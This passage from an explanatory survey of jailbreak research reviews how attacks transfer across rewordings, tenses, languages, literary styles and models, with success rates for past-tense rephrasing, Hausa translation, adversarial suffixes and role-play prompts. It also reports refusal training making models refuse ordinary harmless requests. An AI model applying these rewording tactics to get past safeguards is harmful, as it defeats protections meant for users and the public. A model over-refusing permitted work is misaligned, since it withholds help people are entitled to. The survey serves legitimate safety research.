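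| Llama 2 7B | 0.748 | 47.92% | 0.029 | 59.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.737 | 40.88% | 0.038 | 4.65% |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.715 | 20.70% | 0.040 | 4.81% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.683 | 2.45% | 0.035 | 1.90% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.670 | 0.40% | 0.034 | 4.66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.754 | 41.30% | 0.031 | 6.29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.695 | 6.10% | 0.033 | 3.81% |
| o3 | 0.743 | 29.70% | 0.030 | 8.15% |

Anonto and colleagues emphasize that Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refuse almost exactly the same share of prompts but have Confusion Rates of 41% and 0.4%. That hundredfold gap comes mostly from where the threshold is set. The models' average scores differ by only 0.067, but the threshold of 0.75 is just above Mistral's average and far above Qwen's. If the scores followed bell curves with the published means and spreads, 37% of Mistral's and 1% of Qwen's would exceed the threshold.

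The bigger problem is that none of the three metrics counts how often paraphrases get different outcomes. They cover only rejected prompts, each of which is compared only with accepted ones, so the outcomes always differ. The score then measures how differently the model processes the two texts, and it goes up when their wording is less alike. The neighbors also come from the whole collection and need not be paraphrases of the rejected prompt. A high Confusion Index could therefore mean that a model contradicts itself on close paraphrases, or that the nearest accepted prompts were quite different texts. (It's also unclear how the researchers got token embeddings and probabilities for OpenAI's models, which aren't open.)

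A direct test would compare how often paraphrases and random pairs of prompts get different outcomes. Since Mistral 7B refuses 4.65% of the prompts in ParaGuard, two drawn at random get different outcomes only 2 × 0.0465 × 0.9535 = 8.9% of the time. For Llama 2 13B, it's 47%. If paraphrases got different outcomes much less often than random pairs did, similarity would help predict transfer. The published results don't include this comparison, although the data for it must exist.

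### Rewording harmful requests

As part of their work on adversarial suffixes, Ball and colleagues had Vicuna write ten rephrasings of each harmful request. They measured how far each rephrasing moved the request along the refusal direction and how much the attack success rate changed. Rephrasings that the model represents as more refusable should be harder to attack, so the correlation should be negative. The correlations were statistically significant but small, at −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2. Squaring them shows that movement along the refusal direction accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in the change in success rate for Qwen and 3% for Llama 3.2.

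The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, since noise in the measured success rates pulls the correlation toward zero. The instructions also allowed Vicuna to put the request into a hypothetical scenario, which is itself an attack tactic, so some of the rephrasings may have changed more than the wording. The experiment didn't test whether rephrasings closer to the original had more similar success rates, as the assumption about similarity predicts.

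Changing a request's tense is a clearer case of a small rewording with a large effect. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) reported in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* that models which refused a harmful request often answered it when it was put in the past tense. On 100 requests, success against GPT-4o rose from 1% to 88% with 20 differently worded attempts per request, according to a GPT-4 judge. With a stricter judge, the second figure was 65%. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time, so the extra attempts explain only part of the increase.

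Putting requests in the future tense also helped, but less than the past tense did. It worked on 61% of requests to GPT-4o but only 5% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 53% for the past tense on Claude. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before answering, complied with 78% of past-tense requests, though many of its answers were too general to be of much use to an attacker.

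Many responses to questions about the past contained the forbidden content, and the judges were supposed to score whether the response met the original request. This weakens the objection that such questions aren't paraphrases. The objection has some basis, because how people once did something is partly a historical question, and a model can answer it responsibly without giving instructions.

Training on past-tense examples can close this gap. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on data in which 5% of the examples were refusals of past-tense requests, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0% on requests that weren't in the training data. However, the model also refused 22% of harmless requests on similar topics, up from 3%.

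Tense still affects how models from late 2025 respond, though not in quite the same way as it affected earlier models. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus on 60 harmful requests, each written in several tenses. They based the requests on threats in West Africa, such as local kinds of fraud.

| Share of safe responses | Present | Past | Future |
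|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45.8% | 15.8% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.0% | 12.5% | 45.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2% | 18.3% | 66.7% |
| All three | 40.0% | 15.6% | 57.2% |

The past tense still makes models less safe. The future tense also did in 2024, but now it makes them safer than the present tense does. With 360 responses per tense, chance can't explain differences this large. But the safety rates aren't comparable with those from 2024. Only 40% of responses to the plain requests were safe, so evidently either these requests were much less likely to trigger the models' safeguards or the judge was much stricter. Some of the requests were about cheating in exams, where it's natural to treat a question about what students used to do as harmless.

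### Closeness to learned refusals

There is also evidence that similarity matters. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied how a model that has learned to refuse certain requests responds to similar but harmless prompts. Suppose the library's developer trains its chatbot to refuse "Write a summary of this novel that gives away the ending." The chatbot may learn to associate the whole sentence with refusal, and then also refuse "Write a summary of this novel." Xue and colleagues call the harmless part of such a request a refusal trigger.

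GPT-4o removed the harm from the harmful requests in a safety training set and kept everything else. It then reworded each resulting trigger in three steps, each further from the original. The first step changed only the phrasing, while the last dropped some details. The table shows how often two models refused these prompts before and after safety training, which gave refusals 20% of the weight and ordinary helpful answers the rest.

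| Prompt | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Mild rewording | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Looser rewording | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Loosest rewording | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

(The Llama 3 model is a version whose refusals someone had largely removed, which is why it refused so little at first. The training methods for the two models also differed slightly.)

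Models refuse steadily less often as prompts get further from those they learned to refuse. Before training, Llama 3 refused all four kinds of rewording at nearly the same low rate, so its drop can't be due to looser rewordings sounding less risky. For Llama 2, that explains part of the drop. Even the loosest rewordings drew far more refusals after training than before, so the learned refusals generalize quite far. When Xue and colleagues trained Llama 3 on refusals alone, it refused at least 96% of the prompts at every distance.

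They found the same pattern in a fine-tuned Llama 2 model's activations. Harmless test prompts that the model rejected had a higher average cosine similarity to their closest refusal triggers than the prompts it accepted did. This similarity was measured in the target model itself, which fits Ball and colleagues' finding that the target's activations predict transfer better than a separate encoder does.

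This is good evidence that similarity affects the rate of refusal, but it doesn't show that a prompt and its paraphrase get the same outcome. Llama 3 refused 71.4% of the triggers and 70.6% of the mild rewordings. These rates could be nearly equal even if the outcomes within each pair were unrelated, in which case 41% of pairs would disagree. Finding out how many pairs actually disagree would require the individual responses. The study also uses harmless prompts, as ParaGuard does. For attacks, it suggests that rewording a harmful request to be less like the training examples should weaken refusal, as long as the model can still identify what the user wants.

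Sometimes nearly identical prompts should get different outcomes. In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 300 pairs of tasks for AI agents that differ in a single fact, such as whether a policy permits a file transfer. When they asked six models whether the action was safe, the models blocked it 53 to 73 percentage points more often in the unsafe version. When the models had to choose their next action, the gap was only 2 to 42 points. One model, GLM-4.7-Flash, took the action in 100% of safe cases and 98% of unsafe ones. A tool that merged the two versions as duplicates would remove the comparison that reveals this failure.

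### Distant texts with the same request

Conversely, two texts can make the same request but be far apart in embedding space, as when a prompt is translated into a rare language or re-encoded. Hossain and colleagues found that one common encoder rates these versions as only slightly more similar to the original than an unrelated text is. If the target model can read them, it still receives the same request.

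Translation can make a model either more or less safe. Said and Sani had native speakers write each of their prompts in Hausa, a major West African language with little training data, as well as in English. GPT-5.1 gave safe responses to 45.4% of the English prompts and 30.8% of the Hausa ones. Claude 4.5 Opus was safer in Hausa (44.6%) than in English (37.1%), and Gemini 3 Pro differed little between the two (27.9% in Hausa and 25.4% in English). The similarity of each pair is the same for all three models, so it can't predict these differences between them.

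The effect of translation also depends on the rest of the wording. For GPT-5.1, translating present-tense prompts from English to Hausa roughly halved the share of safe responses, from 61.7% to 30.0%. For past-tense prompts, the share was already low in English and barely changed, from 16.7% to 15.0%.

Counts of how often the two versions of a prompt had the same outcome would be useful, but the ones Said and Sani report aren't reliable. They report that GPT-5.1 was safe in English and unsafe in Hausa for only 18 prompts. Their totals imply 109 safe responses in English and 74 in Hausa, so at least 35 prompts must have changed in that direction. The overall percentages are consistent with one another.

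A change of style within one language can have an even larger effect. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful requests from a standard benchmark in unfamiliar literary and scholarly styles and sent them to 31 models. The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%. The average success rate for rewritten requests ranged from 17% on Anthropic's models to more than 65% on several other developers' models. The rewriting changes more than vocabulary and tone, so distance from familiar requests may not explain the whole gap, but Xue and colleagues' results would lead us to expect a gap in this direction.

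The type of change made to a prompt predicts an attack's success better than the semantic distance from the original does. In *Alphabet Index Mapping*, Husain (2025) ran a small test of three re-encodings on GPT-4 with 50 requests. The re-encodings had almost the same average similarity to the originals (0.68 to 0.69), but they succeeded on 94%, 94% and 76% of requests.

An attacker can apply a translation or re-encoding, like a suffix, to any number of requests. Its overall success rate against a model is therefore probably a better guide to transfer than its embedding distance from the original text, which mostly reflects how poorly the encoder represents the transformed text.

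## Transfer across models

Tests of transfer across models keep the prompt fixed and change the target model, the reverse of the experiments on requests and wordings. A useful measure of similarity therefore has to compare two models instead of two prompts.

Researchers studying image classifiers had already looked for such a measure, and Ball and colleagues summarize three of their explanations. Tramèr and colleagues (2017) worked out properties of the data that make attacks transfer between simple models. Demontis and colleagues (2019) pointed to the models' complexity and the similarity of their gradients, which describe how a model's output responds to small changes in the input. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found that different models tend to learn the same "non-robust features", patterns that help with classification but that a tiny change to the image can disrupt.

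### Measuring the similarity of two models

Much of the evidence for language models comes from Angell, Brinkmann and He's *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), the published version of their 2025 preprint. They applied 33 attack strategies from an existing benchmark to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts. They sent these to 20 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from three families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They collected ten responses per prompt from each model, about two million in total. As in the preprint, an attack's strength on a model is its mean score from the judge, and its success is its highest score.

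To compare two models, they used mutual nearest-neighbor similarity, which works as follows:

1. Give both models the same harmless prompts, and record each model's activations at the last token of each prompt, at a layer somewhere from the middle of the network onward.
2. Within each model separately, find the k prompts whose activations are closest to those of a given prompt. These are its nearest neighbors.
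3. Count the neighbors that the two models have in common, and divide by the number of different prompts that appear in either list.
4. Average the result over all prompts.

Writing N₁(i) and N₂(i) for the neighbors of prompt i in the two models, and n for the number of prompts, this is

similarity = (1/n) Σ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / |N₁(i) ∪ N₂(i)|

Suppose k is 2, and A, B, C and D are harmless questions for the library's chatbot. The prompts nearest to A are B and C in one model, and B and D in the other. The models share one neighbor (B) out of three (B, C and D), so the overlap for A is 1/3. If the overlaps for B, C and D are 1, 1/3 and 1, the similarity of the two models is the average of all four overlaps, 2/3.

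Much overlap is inevitable with only four prompts. But if there were 10,000 prompts with 100 neighbors each, two models that arranged the prompts in unrelated ways would share about one neighbor per prompt, for a similarity of about 0.005, so a similarity of 0.3 would be far above chance.

The measure works even if the models have activation vectors of different lengths or split text into different tokens, because it never compares one model's activations directly with the other's. The models can also have different numbers of layers, since the layer is chosen by relative depth.

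Embedding distance is informative here, but it plays a different role than in red-teaming tools. The distances between harmless prompts describe how one model arranges ordinary text, so that it can be compared with how another model does. Nobody infers from them that two prompts exploit the same weakness. A component shared by all embeddings mostly leaves the nearest neighbors unchanged, but dominant dimensions could still distort the comparison. For example, if two models both group prompts mainly by punctuation, they will look similar even though this may have little to do with their answers.

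### Similar models and shared weaknesses

Angell and colleagues studied all 190 pairs of 20 models. For each pair, they measured how well an attack's strength on one model predicted its success on the other, and compared this with how similar the two models were. More similar models generally shared more attacks. In a talk about the study, Angell (2026) called the correlation loose, although it was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

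The exceptions were mostly dissimilar pairs of models that showed strong transfer. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer. So high similarity is a good reason to expect an attack to transfer, but low similarity doesn't reliably predict failure.

Some attacks work well on almost every model, which makes strong transfer between dissimilar models less surprising. Suppose half the prompts use a strategy that succeeds 50% of the time on any model, the other half use one that succeeds 10% of the time, and success is otherwise random. Even if results on the first model show only which strategy is stronger, they predict success on the second with an AUROC of 0.74. As with framings in embedding space, an attack's general strength can be mistaken for a weakness the models share.

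Model family is another complication. Pairs from the same family have higher similarity, but they may also share training data, and developers sometimes train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Two models could therefore have similar activations and the same gaps in their safety training without the similarity causing the gaps or the reverse. The 190 pairs also provide far fewer than 190 independent observations, because each model appears in 19 of them.

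A listener at the talk raised a more fundamental objection, that a Llama model would have almost the same activations on harmless prompts just before and just after its refusal training, even though only the later version refuses harmful requests. The listener suggested measuring similarity on harmful or borderline prompts instead. Angell accepted that one could construct such a counterexample, but argued that harmless prompts make for a harder test, so finding a correlation with them is a stronger result. That seems right, but all 20 models had gone through safety training, and the rule that similar models share attacks may depend on that.

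Transfer also depends on the type of attack. Attacks that use a persona transferred far more often than ciphers, which disguise the text of a request. Angell and colleagues suggest that natural-language attacks exploit something models have in common, while ciphers rely on the quirks of a single model. A simpler explanation may be that ciphers work only on models that can read them. Angell and colleagues give an example in which a model got the gist of a disguised request but produced nothing useful. When an attack fails to transfer because the second model lacks a skill, the failure is little evidence about that model's safeguards.

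### Making two models more similar

A correlation can't show whether similarity makes attacks transfer, so Angell and colleagues tested this with distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the responses of another (the teacher). They chose three teacher-student pairs from different families, each with a student smaller than its teacher. The teacher supplied responses to harmless prompts only. The training data also included refusals the student had written itself, because training on harmless examples alone tends to weaken a model's safeguards.

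Similarity rose early in training and then leveled off. The largest increase was from 0.28 to 0.42, when Qwen2.5-14B imitated the largest Gemma 2 model. If every prompt had the same overlap, the share of neighbors the two models had in common would have risen from 44% to 59%. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. These are large changes, given that similarities above 0.5 were rare among the original models. Distilling an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model into a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family had almost no effect on similarity.

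Transfer from student to teacher also rose for all three pairs. The measure was

transfer = average success on the teacher, over all attacks with at least a given strength on the student

Distillation changes the student but not the teacher, so it can't make any attack in the fixed set work better on the teacher. It only changes which attacks are strong enough on the student to be included in the average. Suppose ten attacks are strong on the student and four of them work on the teacher, so transfer is 40%. If distillation makes the student resist three of the six that fail on the teacher, transfer rises to 4/7, or 57%, even though the same four attacks work on the teacher.

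One well-known role-play attack had a strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen2.5-7B but was much weaker on Llama-3.1-8B. After distillation from Llama, the Qwen model resisted the attack far better, although nobody had trained it against that attack. Imitating Llama's harmless answers made Qwen's weaknesses more like Llama's. This made Qwen a better guide to Llama's weaknesses, but it did not make Llama easier to attack.

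A second experiment doesn't have this limitation, because Angell and colleagues made new suffixes against each student before and after distillation. The suffixes made afterward worked on the teacher more often, and the improvement was greater for the larger models. Since the attacks themselves changed, distillation could lead to prompts that attacking the original student would not have produced.

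This is good evidence that distillation increases transfer, but less clear evidence that similarity is the reason. Distillation also changes a student's style and how it begins its answers, and either could affect which attacks work. The increases in transfer did not closely follow the increases in similarity, which Angell and colleagues attributed to measuring similarity at a single layer. They wrote in the preprint's abstract that raising similarity "causally" increases transfer, but used "systematically" in the published abstract, which fits the evidence better.

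When a listener asked whether the student's new robustness came from the teacher or from fine-tuning in general, Angell replied that there wasn't enough evidence to tell. A useful control would be to distill from a different teacher and check whether transfer to the original teacher rises just as much. Similarity might also be a proxy for the actual cause, a possibility acknowledged in the talk.

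### Attacks on inputs and attacks on activations

Two models can behave identically without sharing every weakness. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) distinguishes data-space attacks, which change the input (such as the words of a prompt), from representation-space attacks, which directly change the vectors inside a model. It argues that data-space attacks transfer readily, while representation-space attacks transfer only if the models' internal geometries align.

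Two tiny networks show why. Each takes an input with two entries, (x₁, x₂), turns it into an activation, and outputs a single number.

- The first network leaves the input as it is, so its activation is (x₁, x₂). It outputs the first entry, x₁.
- The second network rotates the input by a quarter turn, so its activation is (−x₂, x₁). It outputs the second entry, which is also x₁.

The networks give the same output for every input. If an attacker adds 1 to x₁, both outputs rise by 1, so the data-space attack transfers perfectly. But if the attacker adds 1 to the first entry of the activation, the first network's output rises by 1 and the second's doesn't change. A random rotation has nearly the same effect in a network with thousands of dimensions. With 4,096, the second output would typically move by only about 1/64 as much as the first.

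Experiments on language models are consistent with this. The preprint tested "soft prompts", vectors that an attacker feeds into a model in place of words. These worked against the models they were made for and did not transfer to independently developed ones. But they transferred, often just as successfully, among 13 versions of one 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in their fine-tuning. For the same text, the average cosine similarity between activations was above 0.9 for any two of these versions and below 0.05 for independently developed models.

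The same distinction could explain why image attacks often fail to transfer between models that take both images and text, even though text attacks on such models did transfer. Text enters every model as tokens, but an image first passes through a component that turns it into vectors, and each developer trains that component separately. An attack hidden in an image is therefore more like an attack on activations.

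The two studies use different measures of similarity, so this supports the view that transfer comes from shared representations less than it first seems to. Rotation doesn't change the distances between points, so the two tiny networks have the same nearest neighbors and a mutual nearest-neighbor similarity of 1, but the representation-space attack still fails completely. Angell and colleagues' measure therefore can't detect whether two models' activations line up in the way such attacks require.

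Ordinary prompts can transfer between models that don't have similar representations. If two models respond identically to every text, any prompt that breaks one also breaks the other, even if their activations differ. Shared representations may make similar responses more likely, but whether a prompt transfers depends on the responses. This is another possible reason why some model pairs with low representational similarity show strong transfer, and it suggests comparing models by their responses instead.

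Activations can still be very useful for predicting transfer between models with a common origin. *One Leak Away* (2025) studied models that different developers had fine-tuned from the same base. A probe trained on the base model's activations and on attack outcomes for several fine-tuned versions predicted whether attacks would transfer to a version not used in its training. For versions of Llama-2-7B, its accuracy was about 75% or higher from roughly the 15th layer onward. How good that is depends on how often attacks transfer. If 70% of them failed, always predicting failure would be 70% accurate.

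### Why suffixes often fail on other models

Adversarial suffixes are data-space attacks, but they often don't transfer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Guiding not Forcing*. They used a slightly modified version of Zou and colleagues' method to search for suffixes on 20 requests, then tested the suffixes on 200. The table shows average success rates over three runs for suffixes from two source models.

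| Target | Suffixes made on Llama-3-8B | Suffixes made on Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The source model itself | 31.5% | 50.8% |
| The other Llama model | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4 | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 17.8% | 18.7% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 24.0% | 32.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 31.5% | 25.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.8% | 57.3% |
| Average of the seven targets | 18.4% | 20.5% |

The two columns rank the six targets they share in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.94), so the attack success rate seems to depend much more on the target than on the source. Suffixes made for either Llama model worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on the model they were made for, and almost never worked on the other Llama model, though both come from the same developer. The rates varied a lot between runs (the 46.8% has a standard deviation of 17.9 points), but not enough to hide this pattern.

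Transfer between models can depend heavily on direction, as with Llama 3.2 and Qwen, where hardly any suffix made on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. A symmetric measure of similarity can't capture this difference, because it gives the same value in both directions. To predict a success rate, we also need to know how vulnerable the target model is.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, studied what goes wrong when a suffix is used on another model. They had each model complete a sentence about the intent of a prompt, then deleted parts of the prompt one at a time to measure how much each part affected the prediction. They call this effect perceived importance and express it as shares that add up to 100%. The source model was the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and the target was the 13-billion-parameter version. The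 table gives their results for one harmful request.

| Share of importance | Source model | Target model |
|---|---|---|
| The two words that reveal the harm, without a suffix | 58% | 58% |
| The same two words, with the suffix | 15% | 26% |
| The suffix | 63% | 35% |

On the source model, the suffix draws most of the importance away from the words that reveal the harm, but it draws away much less on the target model, which refuses. The effect weakened similarly for an attack that surrounded the request with readable text, which accounted for 67% of the importance on the source and 43% on the target.

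Lin and colleagues attribute poor transfer between models to overfitting. The search keeps adjusting the suffix until it works on one model, so the suffix ends up relying on details of that model's parameters. To support this, they swapped the two halves of the suffix and tested it on the source model again. The suffix's share of importance fell from 63% to 40%, even though it contained the same tokens. A suffix this sensitive to the order of its tokens can easily fail on a model with different parameters.

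This also fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that suffixes which dominate a model's activations work on more requests. A suffix that dominates one model's activations may not dominate another's. But the importance figures come from single examples, and a change in importance that accompanies a refusal may not be its cause.

These failures seem to conflict with the result that highly similar models always share attacks. Meade and colleagues also found that suffixes didn't transfer reliably between the two Llama 2 models, even though they belong to the same family. This is probably because the larger comparison used a fixed set of 33 strategies that hadn't been optimized against any of the 20 models. Similar models may respond alike to a role-play scenario written for chatbots in general, but differently to a string that a search has fitted to one of them.

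### From large models to small ones

Most research on transfer starts with an attack on a small open model and tries it on a larger one. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) instead tested transfer from large models to small ones and used the result for defense. They made 30,000 attack prompts against three large models (14 to 72 billion parameters), using three attack methods and 50 harmful requests. They then tried the prompts on six small models (125 million to about one billion parameters), and a safety classifier labeled each response as safe or unsafe.

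Transfer rates varied with the attack method and the small model used. But a defender only needs an attack to produce more unsafe responses than harmless prompts do, even if it doesn't transfer reliably. Cai and colleagues drew 20 responses to each prompt from a small model. The share labeled unsafe was almost always close to zero for harmless prompts and often well above zero for attacks made with the suffix search, though some of those attacks produced no unsafe responses.

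Their safeguard therefore has a small model draft 20 responses to each prompt first, and blocks the prompt if at least four of them (more than 15%) are unsafe. If the drafts were independent, a prompt with a 10% chance of an unsafe response would be blocked 13% of the time, and one with a 30% chance 89% of the time. With the smallest model writing the drafts, the safeguard reduced the rate of missed attacks by an average of 32.4%, compared with a classifier that reads only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for suffixes but less than 8% for a method that produces more readable attacks. Accuracy on harmless prompts stayed at 98%.

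Cai and colleagues also report that drawing more responses barely raises the transfer rate. This is expected, because they define the rate as the average share of successful responses. If each response to a prompt has a 10% chance of being unsafe, that share stays around 10% regardless of the number of responses. But the probability of at least one unsafe response rises from 10% with one response to 88% with 20.

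These results are harder to interpret as evidence that large and small models share weaknesses. OPT-125M, the smallest of the six, is a plain language model without safety training, so it might well give an unsafe response to the harmful request with no attack attached. In that case, the attack hasn't transferred in any interesting sense, because there was no safety training to overcome. Comparing attacks with harmless prompts can't settle this, since the two differ in both the request and the attack. That would require comparing each attack with the same harmful request on its own. The distinction doesn't matter for the safeguard, because a defender wants to block harmful requests with or without an attack.

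### How judges inflate transfer

In Angell and colleagues' experiments, weaker judges greatly overestimated transfer because they often counted any response that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contained nothing harmful. The team switched to a judge that scores whether a response actually provides the harmful content.

The overestimate can be large because the judge tends to wrongly count the same prompts as successes on every model. Suppose 100 attacks are tried on two models. Ten succeed on the first model, and two of those also succeed on the second, so true transfer is 20%. Another 30 attacks garble the request so badly that both models give a muddled but harmless answer. A judge that checks only for refusals counts 40 successes on the first model. At least 32 of these also count as successes on the second, so transfer appears to be at least 80%.

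Ciphers and nonsense strings are especially likely to cause this error because they can make a request hard to read. A better judge would therefore tend to lower the apparent transfer of ciphers more than that of persona attacks, whose requests stay readable. The choice of judge can affect comparisons between types of attack as much as it affects overall rates.

Small models make judging even harder. The classifier that Cai and colleagues used reads both the prompt and the response, so a harmful prompt may contribute to an unsafe label even when the response is useless. In one of their published examples of transfer, the prompt asks for help with a bot that posts hate speech, and the smallest model responds with speculation about how often the bot would try to kill it. The response doesn't refuse the request, but it wouldn't help anyone build the bot.

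Taking the best of several responses magnifies a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of harmless responses as successes, and its errors are independent, it will count at least one of ten harmless responses as a success 18% of the time. But using too few responses can miss attacks that do transfer. An attack that works on 5% of tries will fail ten times in a row 60% of the time, and so appear not to transfer at all. Angell considers ten responses per prompt far too few to detect rare successes, and has since worked on estimating success rates as low as one in several thousand.

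## Comparing models by their responses

Comparing the internal representations of two models requires access to their activations, which the providers of most commercial models don't allow, but responses are available from any model that accepts prompts. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compare 82 models from 24 providers using only their responses. They posted the study in May 2026, and the results below come from their November revision.

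### A map of models

Their method, the Data Kernel Perspective Space, turns each model into a point on a map. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, describe the steps:

1. Send the same m probes (test prompts) to every model and collect one or more responses to each.
2. Turn each response into a vector with an embedding model.
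3. For each model and probe, average the vectors. This gives every model a table X with one row per probe.
4. Calculate the distance between every two models from their tables.
5. Find points in a space with only a few dimensions whose distances match the calculated ones as closely as possible. This last step is called multidimensional scaling.

The distance between models f and g is

D(f, g) = (1/m) ‖X_f − X_g‖

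where ‖ ‖ means squaring every entry, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Some later papers divide by √m or not at all, which changes the scale of the map but not its shape.

Suppose three library chatbots respond four times to each of two probes, both of which ask for the ending of a novel. The embedding of a refusal is (1, 0) and that of an answer is (0, 1). Chatbot A always refuses, B answers each probe one time in four, and C always answers. For both probes, the average embedding is (1, 0) for A, (0.75, 0.25) for B and (0, 1) for C.

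- **A and B:** each row of the tables differs by (0.25, −0.25). The four squares add up to 0.25, whose root is 0.5, so the distance is 0.5/2 = 0.25.
- **B and C:** each row differs by (0.75, −0.75), and the distance is 1.5/2 = 0.75.
- **A and C:** each row differs by (1, −1), and the distance is 2/2 = 1.

Since 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, the three chatbots fit on a line, with A at 0, B at 0.25 and C at 1. Here, that one dimension is the rate at which each chatbot gives endings away. Real responses also differ in length, style and accuracy, which all affect the distances.

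The map can predict behavior on prompts that weren't among the probes. In a demonstration from the 2024 paper, 550 copies of one Llama 2 model each received a different statement about either Ronald Fisher's work in statistics or his support for eugenics. A map based on 100 questions about Fisher separated the two groups. It also helped predict how often each copy would say "yes" when asked whether Fisher was great, which wasn't one of the 100 questions. But different probes give different maps, and according to the paper, one probably can't tell which probes will work best without some prior knowledge of the models.

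### Predicting which models are easy to attack

Helm, Liu and Yang used 2,622 probes from MultiBreak, a benchmark of attacks spread over several messages. They sent only the last message of each attack, so some probes may have lost part of what made them attacks. They sorted the probes into 11 harmful categories, such as financial fraud and hate speech, and a harmless control category.

Two judges scored the responses. One checked for 30 refusal phrases, and the other, GPT-4o mini, decided whether the response gave substantive help. Of 38,947 responses scored by both, the phrase check counted 51% as successful attacks and GPT-4o mini counted 23%. The two judges ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87, so conclusions about which models are easier to attack are more reliable than those about how often attacks succeed.

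To predict a new model's attack success rate, one sends it a few probes, places it on the map, and estimates its rate from the models whose rates are known. This relies on nearby models having similar success rates. An alternative is to skip the map and use the new model's success rate on the same probes as the estimate. A combined method takes a weighted average of the two estimates.

Helm, Liu and Yang tested this on the 79 models with complete data. Among other things, they measured how well each method identified the quarter of models that were easiest to attack, using the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged models that belong to that quarter, and recall is the share of that quarter that the method flags. The area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.25, and a perfect ranking would score 1.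 The combined method scored 0.84 with ten probes and 0.94 with 50, which is 98% fewer probes than a full evaluation.

At 50 probes, however, the map contributes very little to this result. The combined method puts 84% of its weight on the plain success rate, up from 17% with a single probe, and its average error is only 0.003 lower than that of the plain success rate. For comparison, if attacks succeed on a model half the time, the success rate measured on 50 random probes is off by an average of 0.056 through chance alone.

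The map is much more useful when there are few probes. With five probes, the same chance error was 0.19, and the combined method reduced the average error across models by 0.052. The map alone identified the easiest targets better than the plain success rate (0.67 against 0.59 with the phrase list as judge, and 0.66 against 0.60 with GPT-4o mini).

The researchers repeated the analysis on 100 versions of one small model, Gemma-3-4B, that differed only in their system prompts. Success rates ranged from 22% to 80%, so the system prompt alone can make a large difference. The combined method scored 0.62 with five probes and 0.86 with 50, somewhat worse than it did across different models.

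### The Rasch model

A much simpler statistical model provides a tougher comparison. The Rasch model comes from educational testing, where it describes a student's chance of answering a question correctly. Applied to attacks, it gives each attack one number for its strength and each target one number for its resistance, and nothing else affects the outcome:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength − resistance))

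The log-odds of success therefore equal the attack's strength minus the target's resistance. If a target has a resistance of 1, an attack with a strength of 2 succeeds 73% of the time, and one with a strength of −1 succeeds 12% of the time.

Knowing the attacks' strengths helps correct for an unlucky choice of probes. If half of all attacks are strong and half are weak, this target's overall success rate is about 43%. If eight of the ten probes happen to be strong, we'd expect 61% of the probes to succeed. The Rasch model adjusts for the high share of strong probes, so its estimate of the overall rate isn't inflated by them.

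With ten or more probes, the Rasch model predicted susceptibility better than the map alone. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, found a similar crossover on some ordinary benchmarks. The table shows the average error in predicting a model's score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. When testing each model, they removed its whole family from the models with known scores.

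| Method | 1 query | 4 queries | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the other models | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Score on the queries asked | 0.353 | 0.167 | 0.079 | 0.039 |
| Rasch model | 0.311 | 0.139 | 0.065 | 0.031 |
| Map | 0.147 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.070 |

With few queries, the map does much better than the Rasch model, but it improves slowly because more queries can't make the nearest known model any more similar to the new one. On a medical exam, the Rasch model overtook the map only at 64 queries, and on legal questions it was still slightly behind at 64. On translation, which is scored by degree rather than as right or wrong, the map was better throughout.

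Setting β, the weight on semantic similarity, to zero in the formula from the first section leaves essentially a Rasch model. That model can't represent a weakness that only some prompts share, but it still predicts a target's overall success rate well.

But an overall success rate is an average over 2,622 attacks. If a target is unusually weak against one group of attacks and unusually resistant to another, these differences largely cancel out. The Rasch model can therefore predict the average accurately and still be wrong about individual attacks.

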